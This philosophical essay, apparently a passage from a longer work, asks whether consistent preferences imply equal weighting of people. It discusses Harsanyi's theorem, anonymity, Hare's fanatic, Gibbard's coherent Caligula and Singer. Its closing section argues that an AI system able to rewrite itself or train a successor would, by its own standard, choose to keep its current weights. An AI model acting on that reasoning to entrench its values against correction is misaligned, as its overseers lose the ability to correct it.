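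If the agency has compared every pair of towns, a town's score is the average of its logarithms against all the towns, counting 0 for itself. For the near-first agency, A scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, B scores (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, and C scores −2/3. Subtracting one town's score from another's gives the same repaired logarithms as before. *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* (2017) traces this way of finding weights to work by Crawford and Williams and by De Graan in 1980.

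Converted back from logarithms, the two parts multiply to give the original rates:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic agency: original rates | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ranking part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circular part | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Near-first agency: original rates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranking part | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| Circular part | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.79 |

The near-first agency's rates contain a weaker version of the cyclic agency's loop. That loop favours C over A, so it offset some of A's advantage. Deleting it leaves C worse off against A.

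The squared-change rule therefore makes the weights equal only if every town's score is zero, which means that the agency favours each town as much as it disfavours it across all of that town's comparisons. A bias that always runs in one direction leaves the weights unequal, however inconsistent its size.

The near-first agency always puts A first and C last, so its order is consistent and only the sizes of its rates clash. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes the same split in a statistical model, separating comparisons that fit some overall order from those that, like the cyclic agency's rates, fit none.

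Larger sets of comparisons can mix the two patterns. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. An agency's comparisons could similarly form cycles among its rich districts and among its poor ones while always putting rich districts ahead of poor ones. Repair would remove the cycles within each group but leave the bias against the poor districts. Jiang and colleagues also caution that cycles are not necessarily errors. They can arise when a person judges by several criteria at once, and in that case removing them discards something the person cares about.

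A version of this repair occurs in the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and the standard kind gives each answer a single score. Such scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. If the people comparing answers were inconsistent but generally favoured answers that put one group first, the scores could keep that favouritism while losing the cycles. The exact numbers would differ because the fitting method is not least squares. Huang and colleagues propose a model that represents both the overall ranking and the cycles, and it predicted preferences somewhat more accurately than single-score models on a standard benchmark.

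The repair reduces the squared distance between the logarithms of the near-first agency's rates and those of any consistent set of weights by 1/3. For equal weights, the squared distance falls from 3 to 8/3, so by this measure the agency comes closer to treating the towns equally even though the gap between A and C widens. This doesn't indicate a pull towards equality, because the squared distance to weights of 100:10:1 falls by the same amount.

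Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* discusses a similar result about degrees of belief. Julia Staffel argues that some way of nudging incoherent beliefs towards coherence is guaranteed to make them both more accurate and less open to exploitation, though Konek thinks her strategy needs a small adjustment. The facts determine whether beliefs are accurate. If there are correct weights for people's lives, and they are consistent, the squared-change repair also brings an agency closer to them overall. But the people of C could still reasonably object that the comparison that matters most to them has moved the wrong way.

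### One price per life

One well-known argument seems to show that consistency favours equal treatment. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky borrows an example from a psychology experiment published in 2000, in which a hospital administrator named Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most participants were angry that he would even consider the question.

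Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and supposes that he cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert could spend $1 million on the transplant, which saves one life, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected 100. If he paid for the transplant and turned down the machine, he could switch and save two more people, with $900,000 left over. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he had one price for a life. At a price of $500,000, for example, he would buy everything that costs less than that per life saved and nothing that costs more per life.

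There are exceptions. Robert might be unable to afford a large project that is good value, or he might have to spend the last of his budget on something smaller. Yudkowsky also notes that his demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs.

Suppose the hospital pays up to $1,000,000 to save a child but turns down chances to save 70-year-olds at $200,000 each. Moving $1,000,000 from children to older patients would save five people instead of one. If Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, he should therefore end the unequal spending. Consistency removes the partiality here, but only because he counted every life equally from the start and his budget failed to reflect that.

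Yudkowsky then drops that assumption and lets Robert value a ten-year-old's life at five times a 70-year-old's. This Robert will move $100,000 from saving eight older people to saving two children. Six fewer people survive, but he has done better by his own standards. He also needs two prices, because a single price for everyone would now be wasteful. If he pays at most $100,000 to save a 70-year-old, he should pay up to $500,000 to save a child.

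What the argument still rules out is a rate that shifts. Yudkowsky illustrates this with apples and oranges, but the same trades work with patients:

1. Robert starts with plans that would save eight older people and one child.
2. He gives up the eight older people to save two more children, which leaves three children.
3. He gives up one child to save two older people.
4. He gives up another child to save three older people.

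He ends up saving five older people and one child, so three older people have died needlessly. At a fixed rate of five to one, he would have stopped after the first trade, with three children saved. At one to one, he would have refused that trade. Either rate avoids the waste, and the argument gives no reason to choose between them. Yudkowsky likewise says that Robert may value ten-year-old girls and boys differently, provided the rate is consistent. He treats the view that all human lives have equal value as a separate philosophy, utilitarianism.

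The argument gets weaker the more finely Robert divides his patients. If he treats all lives as one good, he must save as many as he can. If he treats children and older people as separate goods, he only has to make sure he couldn't have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other. And if he treats every patient as a separate good, he could justify almost any list of survivors, as long as he couldn't have added someone without dropping someone else.

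### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to change

Katja Grace has asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason to become more coherent, and in which direction it would change. AI Impacts notes that the agent might see nothing wrong with its losses because it approved of each trade.

The two-town relief agency's medicine rate equates four lives in B with two in A, and its rescue rate equates two lives in A with one in B. Four lives in B are therefore worth the same as one, and with enough exchanges any number of lives is worth the same as any other. So the agency could approve of a reform that made it less coherent as readily as one that made it more coherent.

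But the agency presumably also thinks that saving four people in B is better than saving only one of them, and its staff are probably surer of this than of either exchange rate. If so, they have a reason to change the rates. That reason comes from what they care about and how confident they are in each judgment. The clash alone doesn't provide it, because they could also resolve the clash by deciding that three deaths don't matter.

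This does not tell them which rates to adopt, since four survivors in B are better than one under any positive weights. Grace's hypothesis that agents end up close to where they started narrows the options, but a repair can stay close to the original rates and still widen the largest gap, as it does for the near-first agency.

If that agency's staff were sure that a life in A should never count for more than two in C, they could avoid widening the gap by keeping that rate and lowering the other two to about 1.41, which would also make the rates consistent. Or they might decide that distance from headquarters is no reason to value anyone less and adopt equal weights. Equal weights are just as consistent, but they require a total squared change of 3, nine times as much as the smallest repair.

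## Harsanyi's theorem and the step from fixed weights to equal weights

An agency that makes its exchange rates consistent consults only its own judgments. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what follows if an evaluator must also respect the preferences of the people affected. He offered his answer as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally.

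### The theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from n people whose preferences over gambles meet the four conditions for maximizing expected utility. Let uᵢ be person i's utility function. An evaluator, such as the relief agency, also ranks the gambles in a way that meets the conditions, and has the utility function U. The remaining premise is Pareto indifference: whenever every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the evaluator. It follows that there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every outcome x,

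U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

The weighted sum no longer has to be an assumption about what the agency wants, because it follows from the premises.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people sharing out fruit, and the same steps work for patients. Ann lives in town A and Bob in town B. For each of them, full recovery has utility 1 and death has utility 0. A partial recovery has utility a for Ann, meaning she is indifferent between it and a gamble with probability a of full recovery and probability 1 − a of death. Bob's partial recovery has utility b. The agency assigns value 1 to the outcome where both recover fully and 0 to the outcome where both die. Let w_A be the value it assigns to Ann recovering fully while Bob dies, and w_B the value it assigns to Bob recovering fully while Ann dies.

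1. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both patients partially recover or both die. In another, the coin decides which of them partially recovers while the other dies. Ann has an even chance of partial recovery either way, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent, so the agency must be too. The value of both partially recovering therefore equals the value of Ann alone doing so plus the value of Bob alone doing so.
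2. If Bob dies in any case, only Ann's prospects vary. She is indifferent between a partial recovery and a chance a of a full one, so the agency is too, and her partial recovery alone is worth a × w_A. By the same reasoning, Bob's is worth b × w_B.
3. The value of both partially recovering is a·w_A + b·w_B.

On this scale w_A and w_B add up to 1, but the proof puts no other limit on how they divide it.

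Some egalitarians would stop at step 1. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, discuss a similar pair of gambles, which they credit to Roger Myerson. Several authors think society may prefer the gamble in which both people share the same fate, since it cannot leave one better off than the other. An evaluator who agrees has to reject Pareto indifference. The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and according to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), it fails if people act on differing estimates. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small departures from the Pareto condition still leave the evaluation close to a weighted sum.

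### Positive weights, equal or not

Pareto indifference allows a weight to be zero or negative, and Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. The machine-learning paper *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* assumes only Pareto indifference so that the evaluator may go against a sociopath's preference when everyone else is indifferent.

The usual further postulate is strong Pareto, which requires the evaluator to prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Ann would rather recover than die, so if Bob's fate is the same either way, the agency must prefer that she recovers, and w_A must be positive. As *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) explains, variants of Harsanyi's theorem extend this to any number of people. The agency can no longer give Bob zero weight, though it could give him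 a weight of one millionth.

Suppose it has one course of a drug, which would give Ann a 90% chance of full recovery or Bob a 30% chance. Bob needs slightly less than the full course, and the remainder would give Ann a 10% chance. The last two columns show the value of each plan when a recovery counts equally for both, and when Bob's counts ten times as much as Ann's:

| Plan | Ann's chance | Bob's chance | Value at 1:1 | Value at 1:10 |
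|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Ann | 90% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Treat Bob, discard the rest | 0% | 30% | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Treat Bob, give Ann the rest | 10% | 30% | 0.4 | 3.1 |

Both weightings satisfy every premise. Each ranks plans by expected value, and each puts the third plan above the second, as strong Pareto requires. But an agency with equal weights treats Ann, while an agency with the other weighting treats Bob. Across 100 such pairs of patients, the first agency would save about 90 people and the second about 40. No Pareto condition can settle the choice, because Ann and Bob want different things. A money pump cannot settle it either, because both agencies have fixed weights.

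An agency with inconsistent rates that adopted Harsanyi's premises would therefore end up with one set of positive weights. Its bias might disappear or harden, and ensuring that it disappears requires another premise.

### Anonymity

If swapping Ann's and Bob's fates makes no difference, then Ann recovering while Bob dies is exactly as good as the reverse, and so w_A = w_B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state the premise in terms of well-being: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of it. For any two levels p and q, this means that

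u_A(p) + u_B(q) = u_A(q) + u_B(p)

and therefore u_A(p) − u_A(q) = u_B(p) − u_B(q). A rise from one level to another counts the same whoever enjoys it.

Milder bans on favouritism don't rule out unequal weights. Kenneth Arrow's condition against dictators rules out only cases where one person's preferences always prevail. Giving Bob ten times Ann's weight is still allowed, because Ann gets the drug if it would give her a 90% chance and Bob only 5%.

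Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use another version of anonymity, which requires a planner's ranking to stay the same when people swap preferences rather than well-being. This avoids comparing how well off different people are. On its own, though, it would let a planner give double weight to anyone who prefers tea to coffee, as long as the planner did so regardless of who they were. If tea drinkers mostly live in A, the agency could then favour A without looking at addresses. Peitler and Schlag rule this out with further conditions on which information the planner may use.

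The case for anonymity rests on the idea that a person's identity is no reason to count their recovery for more. People who think a mother may put her own child first reject anonymity for mothers, though they may well accept it for relief agencies. Gustafsson and colleagues mention others who reject it because they think there are permissible reasons to discount the welfare of future generations.

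Infinite populations cause a different problem, though a relief agency can probably ignore it. Suppose infinitely many people live, infinitely many die, and the agency could save one more. Strong Pareto implies that it should. But either way there would be infinitely many survivors and infinitely many deaths, so some reshuffling of people turns one outcome into the other, and full anonymity implies that the two are equally good. Goodman and Lederman (2024) report in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that if anonymity covers only swaps among finitely many people, a complete ranking that also satisfies strong Pareto exists, but nobody can describe it explicitly.

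### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had a separate argument for impartiality. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being put in anyone's place, and with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer maximizes expected utility, an outcome for Ann and Bob is worth

½ × (its utility in Ann's place) + ½ × (its utility in Bob's place)

This is an average with equal weights. According to *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi believed that it required no additional ethical postulate. The argument is appealing because someone who doesn't know who they will be cannot bias the outcome towards themselves.

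However, equal chances don't guarantee equal weights. The observer's preferences about life as Ann must match Ann's own, but in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's reconstruction this doesn't settle where the best and worst outcomes for Ann fall on the observer's scale. Suppose the observer gives surviving as Bob a utility of 1 and dying as Bob 0, but gives surviving as Ann 0.5 and dying as Ann 0.4. The observer agrees with both patients that living is better than dying. But saving Bob adds 1 and saving Ann adds only 0.1, so the observer chooses to treat Bob, just as the agency with weights of 1:10 does. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes both of Harsanyi's results as derivations of "weighted utilitarian" rules.

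The philosopher John Rawls, who made this kind of thought experiment famous, rejected Harsanyi's use of it. Rawls's observer may not assign probabilities, takes the place of a representative of a social class rather than an individual, and chooses whatever makes the worst-off position as good as possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think his reason for banning probabilities is spurious. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about how to treat the worst off, but neither meant to favour Bob because of who he is.

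### How a bias can hide in the units

The trick with the observer works because nobody has fixed how large Ann's stake is relative to Bob's. Their separate preferences over gambles don't give their utilities a common unit, and Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that one cannot add their utilities without one.

The agency that counts Bob ten times as much could therefore multiply his utilities by ten, weight everyone equally, and say that it just adds up everyone's utility. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves otherwise defends Harsanyi but accepts the criticism that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

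An agency might do the same thing without noticing. Its manual could require equal weights while its analysts score a recovery in A at 0.1 and one in B at 1, because they assume that people in A have less to live for. It would make the same choices as an agency that openly weighted A and B at 1:10, and anyone who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

There are several ways to fix the units. Harsanyi treats the comparison as a question of fact. He supposes that how much anyone gains from a situation depends on their upbringing, genes and experience, according to psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Our estimates may be badly wrong, but they are still meaningful. He also thinks it gratuitous to assume that two people differ in their capacity for satisfaction if they don't differ in anything we can observe. If they do differ observably, in sex for example, but there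 is no evidence that the difference affects satisfaction, he thinks the assumption is still unwarranted, though the case against it is somewhat weaker. On this approach the analysts would need evidence for their 0.1.

Peitler and Schlag avoid the need for such evidence by giving each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Both of their rules are anonymous, but the result depends heavily on which alternatives are included. In an example from the economist David Pearce, four children would get 1,001 toys under plan x and 1,000 under plan y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. One rule sets each scale by the plans currently on offer. If those are just x and y, one extra toy counts as much as a life, so x scores 4, y scores 1, and the fifth child dies. The other rule sets the scales by everything that could conceivably happen, including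 the death of each of the other children. If every child then has a utility of 0.99 under y, y scores 4.95 and x scores 4.

John Broome has suggested a third approach. As the philosopher Jake Nebel describes it, we put two people's benefits on a common scale by judging whether one counts for more than the other. Equal weights would then be true by definition. An agency that gave Bob priority would have judged his recovery to be a benefit ten times as large, and critics would have to attack that judgment instead of the weights. Harsanyi's approach seems more useful for detecting bias, because it gives critics some evidence to ask for.

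### The Sen–Weymark objection

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that Harsanyi had not shown that the quantity being added is well-being. He derived utilities from people's attitudes to gambles. Suppose these utilities equal the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, whereas one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.2. Ranking outcomes by total utility would favour the equal one, though utilitarianism, which adds up well-being itself, ranks the two as equally good.

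With square-root utilities, each person is also cautious, preferring 5 units for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude to risk with the right attitude to inequality. Utilitarianism follows only if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit is implausible at first sight.

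Greaves replies that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could rank lives as better or worse, but it was not settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another, just as a box "twice the size" of another might have twice the volume or twice the side length. She thinks that Harsanyi offered a reasonable way to make the word precise and that the objection is therefore mostly about semantics. Broome and Mathias Risse reply by appealing to the theory of measurement. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that this reply identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds the proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

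Greaves acknowledges that her reply leaves the weights open, but the Sen–Weymark objection isn't about favouring particular people anyway. If the square root applies to everyone, the sum is still anonymous, but it gives priority to the worse off. Raising someone from 0 to 1 unit of well-being then counts as much as raising someone else from 9 to 16. An outsider who saw only the agency's choices might suspect it of partiality towards one town when it was responding to need. Swapping the two people's circumstances would reveal the difference, because the agency would then give priority to the other person.

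### Sums derived from dominance

Gustafsson and colleagues reach a similar sum without assuming expected utility. Their result for a fixed population of three or more people relies mainly on two principles. The first is that one plan is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The second is that one plan is at least as good as another if each person's possible results under it can be paired with that person's results under the other so that nobody does worse in any pairing. It is better if someone also does better in at least one pairing.

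Together with some technical conditions, these principles imply that the value of a plan is

Σₛ (1/m) Σᵢ φᵢ(fᵢ(s))

where m is the number of equally likely states, fᵢ(s) is person i's lifetime utility in state s, and φᵢ is an increasing function. The function carries the subscript i, so each person may have a different one. If Bob's is ten times Ann's, all the premises still hold. Gustafsson and colleagues note that an impartiality axiom would replace the separate functions with a shared one.

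Their paper uses money pumps only to argue that rankings should be complete. Their theorem for populations of variable size includes anonymity as an axiom, and replacing it with another condition yields a sum that need not treat people alike. Other derivations also rely on a separate axiom for equal treatment. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states Harsanyi's theorem with an added impartiality condition on swapping people, and *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) derives utilitarianism from dominance and anonymity axioms. Richard Hare hoped to get equal weights from the requirement that moral judgments apply universally, which looks less like an assumption about equality.

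## The consistent fanatic, the coherent Caligula and the agent that can rewrite itself

Hare, a moral philosopher at Oxford, based his argument on the word "ought". He argued that someone who says a person ought to do something must accept that anyone ought to do it in a situation with all the same properties. He called this universalizability. He also held that moral judgments are prescriptive, so someone who sincerely agrees with one wants people to act on it. If these two features were enough to make an agency give people equal weight, it could use reasoning to correct a bias that no supplier could punish.

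### What universalizability excludes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells an example from Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963). The law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. A debtor, here called Dan, owes money to Eve, who owes money to Frank. Eve can decide to have Dan locked up without committing herself to anything else. But if she says that she ought to do it, she accepts the principle that creditors should imprison debtors when there is no other way to get paid. It follows that Frank should imprison her, which she is unlikely to want. Hare thought the argument would still hold if Eve had no debts, since her principle would cover the case in which she did.

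A universal principle can't contain the names of particular people or places, so the relief agency can't defend counting lives in A double by saying "because it is A". It could say that every agency should give double weight to people near its headquarters, because that principle contains no names. Its staff would then have to accept that if they lived in the distant town, they should count for half as much.

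In terms of weights, universalizability requires that

wᵢ = f(qᵢ)

where qᵢ describes person i's qualities and circumstances without using any names. Anyone who fits the same description gets the same weight. Anonymity is stricter. Suppose Ann lives near headquarters and recovers, while Bob lives far away and dies. If they swap homes as well as fates, the extra weight moves with the address and the agency values the outcome as before. If they swap only their fates, the outcome becomes worse in the agency's eyes. The agency meets Hare's requirement but violates anonymity.

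Many biases would fail even the weaker requirement. *Ideas Endangering Peace*, a newspaper report of a lecture Hare gave in New Zealand in 1966, describes his distinction between nationalists and fanatics. A nationalist pursues his country's interests without any regard for those of other countries, often by treating trivial differences between countries as relevant. Hare thought this position was easy to attack if the person holding it was prepared to think, presumably because few nationalists would accept the same treatment from a foreign power. A fanatic pursues an ideal at the expense of all other interests, including his own.

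Hare's fanatic is a Nazi who wants all Jews killed and sincerely accepts that he should be killed too if he turned out to be Jewish. His function f gives Jews a negative weight, and he applies it to everyone, including himself. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) set out a liberal's case against such a person to show the scope and limits of moral reasoning. At that stage, Hare conceded that the fanatic could evade the argument, though he expected true fanatics to be very few.

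### Hare's attempt to close the gap

Hare later tightened the argument, and set it out in full in *Moral Thinking* (1981). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral judgment applies to every situation of a given kind, including the one in which the speaker is the victim.
2. To suppose "I am the victim" is to identify with the victim's preferences. Hare thought this was part of what "I" means.
3. The speaker must therefore give the victim's preferences weight, as if they were his own.
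4. Since he is judging for all positions at once, he must weigh everyone's preferences equally, allowing for how strong they are. His own ideal is just one more preference.

Suppose the fanatic's wish to see three people dead has a strength of 10, and each of the three wants to live with a strength of 8. Once he has imagined himself in every position, he has to give up the killing, because their wishes total 24 against his 10. If he put his ideal first anyway, Hare would consider that a kind of egoism. He could still avoid this conclusion by making no moral judgments at all, but then he couldn't say that the killing was right.

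In *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that someone can imagine having a preference without coming to have it. The fanatic can accept that he would want to live if he were Jewish, without now wanting his hypothetical Jewish self to live. Most people think this way about some preferences. Chappell, for example, doesn't want anyone to satisfy the preferences he would have if he were racist. He hopes that his racist self would instead meet a greater variety of people and change his mind.

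Hare knew the difference between the two attitudes, but he thought that fully appreciating the victim's preference would bring the speaker to share it, so someone who didn't share it had not imagined it properly. This is most plausible for pain. If someone claims to imagine agony vividly and feels no aversion to it, perhaps they haven't understood what agony is. But the fanatic can feel that aversion and still let his ideal outweigh it. Hare's argument requires him to give the victim's preference equal weight, and vivid imagination doesn't seem to guarantee that.

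The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt. Napoleon presumably wanted to win at Waterloo, so on Hare's account someone who supposes "I am Napoleon" must give some weight to a French victory. But if being Napoleon is a possible situation like any other, it is hard to see how logic could dictate anyone's attitude towards it. Equal weights do follow if "I" means what Hare thought it meant, though the fanatic can reply that he doesn't use the word that way.

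Hare's conclusion might not protect the victims anyway. A reader of Chappell's post asked what it implies for a small ethnic group in a large racist community. If 30 people each want the three victims dead with a strength of only 1, their preferences total 30 against the victims' 24, so the three die even though every preference counts equally. One could exclude preferences about other people's lives, and Hare sometimes asked only for impartiality between interests, which are narrower than preferences. The encyclopedia's entry points out that such choices are awkward for someone who wants to derive an exact ethical theory from the logic of words.

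### Caligula, and whether coherent agents would converge

Longer reflection might move the fanatic even if the meaning of moral words cannot. Michael Smith defended a strong version of this idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, people have a reason to do something if they would want it done after correcting their false beliefs, learning the relevant facts, and making their desires as coherent and unified as possible. He held that everyone who did this would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He accepted that without this convergence there would be no such reasons.

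Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for cruelty, challenges this view. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has his facts right, and none of his desires conflict. If he gives everyone else's welfare a fixed weight of −1, the proof that an agency with fixed weights can't be money-pumped also applies to him.

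He isn't even partial between his victims. A still stranger Caligula, who welcomed his own suffering as much as anyone else's, would give every person the same weight and satisfy anonymity in full. Only a condition that makes weights positive, such as strong Pareto, would exclude him:

| | Agency that counts A double "because it is A" | Hare's fanatic | Caligula who gives everyone −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
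| Fixed weights | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Universalizability | Violates it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Anonymity | Violates it | Violates it | Meets it |
| Strong Pareto | Meets it | Violates it | Violates it |

Derek Parfit had earlier described a milder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that someone else will feel it. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, although the man need not be mistaken about the facts.

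Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As Chappell (2009) explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street separates two versions of the man. In one, he is indifferent to pain on a Tuesday only while that Tuesday is in the future, and he starts to care at midnight when it begins. A money pump could exploit this version. Suppose that on Monday he is due for a moderately painful operation on Wednesday. He pays to move it to Tuesday, even though it will be agonizing then. When Tuesday comes, he pays to move it back. Unless he planned ahead, he has paid twice for the appointment he started with.

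In the other version, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. This man gives Tuesdays a fixed weight of zero, so nobody can exploit him in this way. Street argues that he also seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. He might live through Tuesday's pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and so not suffer in the ordinary sense.

Chappell thinks this changes the example. If the man feels detached on Tuesdays, he may be responding to a real difference in how much he suffers, and the day of the week is a coincidence. To test this, Chappell has him choose whether a machine will give him intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

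Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever. But that is an intuition about what is worth caring about, and it doesn't reveal a conflict between the man's preferences. Street argues more broadly that people's reasons depend on the values they start from, so she accepts that a truly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She suggests that this sounds outrageous partly because readers picture a human being, and almost any human with cruel desires would also have attachments that conflict with them.

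Smith could answer that coherent desires must be unified as well as free of conflict, with general desires explaining particular ones. The man who ignores Tuesdays cares about all his pain with one unexplained exception, and dropping the exception would make his desires more unified. An agency that favours A for no further reason is in a similar position. But this answer doesn't help with Caligula, whose single aim explains everything he wants. His desires may be more unified than those of most decent people, who care about their families, strangers and their own comfort. Street's argument seems stronger on this point.

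Some researchers reject the assumption of convergence. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls it the "axiom of rational convergence", the claim that rational agents will agree on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans if they have enough time, information and reasoning ability and are free from bias and coercion. The paper proposes an approach to AI safety that doesn't assume convergence on any kind of question, whether of fact or opinion. It also suggests that culture evolves partly by mechanisms other than rational conversation. If so, moral agreement is weaker evidence for Smith's view than it appears, because people might have come to agree for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

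### Singer's expanding circle

Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, describes how reasoning, which he calls "inherently expansionist", could widen people's concern for others. He retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. Darius, King of Persia, asked some Greeks how much he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they refused to do it at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what would make them burn the bodies instead, and they begged him not to mention anything so horrible. Herodotus concluded only that every nation thinks its own customs best. Singer thinks that seeing one's customs as one set among many also leads people to ask what justifies them, and that once they start asking they are unlikely to stop.

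Someone who has to justify their conduct to a whole society needs disinterested reasons, meaning reasons that, unlike "this is good for me", don't depend on who is speaking. Singer extends this into the principle that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. To apply it, he imagines living each of their lives in turn, a method he credits to the philosopher C. I. Lewis and to Hare. In his example, he has promised to have dinner with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill in bed. Singer adds up the three friends' regrets and his own loss of a pleasant evening, and concludes that he should visit his father, whose disappointment would still be greater.

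Singer tests the step from disinterested reasons to equal weights against a rival principle, that everyone ought to pursue their own interests whatever the consequences for others. This form of egoism is disinterested because it gives the speaker no special status. He admits that it is "not self-contradictory" and that someone could hold it and remain unmoved by any objection.

Singer rejects egoism on other grounds. If the egoist is only expressing a personal preference, that preference should count for no more than anyone else's. If the egoist instead claims that the principle is true independently of what anyone wants, the claim requires a mysterious kind of moral fact. Singer thinks ethics doesn't need such facts because evolution and reasoning explain it better. He makes the same argument against treating rules such as "do not lie" as valid whatever their effects.

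The first of these replies assumes its conclusion. Someone who weighs the egoist's principle impartially alongside other people's preferences has already decided to give all preferences equal weight. An egoist need not weigh it that way, and Hare's fanatic need not either. The other reply may also work against Singer, since he thinks any rational being could come to see that their own interests matter no more than the similar interests of others. If that is true regardless of what anyone wants, it looks much like the kind of fact he rejects. If it depends on what people want, it is unclear why a rational being must accept it.

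Singer's argument depends mainly on a norm against arbitrary distinctions, under which people should be treated differently only if there is a relevant difference between them. An agent can be consistent without accepting this norm, but the norm is reasonable, and many agents have grounds to accept it. The relief agency's staff presumably want to be able to defend their decisions to people in both towns. If their only defence of favouring A is that it is nearer to headquarters, they may stop believing that the favouritism is justified. Psychologists have used trolley problems and choices between job candidates to test whether people respond in this way.

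The norm still leaves open which differences are relevant. The fanatic thinks that being Jewish is a relevant difference, not an arbitrary one. Caligula has no interest in defending himself to anyone. Singer asks what morality a group could rationally choose, and he treats what an individual could rationally do as a separate question. He expects rational, social beings anywhere in the universe to tend towards impartiality, though he says the constraints on this tendency could be much stronger or weaker than they are for humans. He may well be right about beings who have to live with one another's judgments, but this gives much less reason to expect impartiality from an agent that needs nobody's approval.

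### An agent that chooses its own weights

So far the agent has had to change its mind by thinking. Some agents might be able to change their weights directly. An AI system could edit its own code or train a successor, and a relief agency could write a binding charter for whoever runs it next.

Suppose the agency gives A three times the weight of B. Its successor will have to choose one of three plans, which would save 60 people in A and 10 in B, 45 in each town, or 10 in A and 60 in B. The table shows what successors with different weights would do, and how good each result is by three different standards:

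| Successor's weights (A:B) | Saved in A | Saved in B | Value at 3:1 | Value at 1:1 | Value at 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 60 | 10 | 190 | 70 | 90 |
| 1:1 | 45 | 45 | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| 1:3 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 190 |

The best successor by the agency's present standard is the one that shares its weights. An agency with equal weights, or one that favoured B, would also choose a successor with its own weights.

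This holds for any weights. Let X be the set of available plans, and let x(v) be the plan that a successor with weights v would choose from it. A successor with the agency's own weights w chooses x(w), which by definition has the highest V_w of all the plans in X. Since x(v) is also in X,

V_w(x(w)) ≥ V_w(x(v)) for every v

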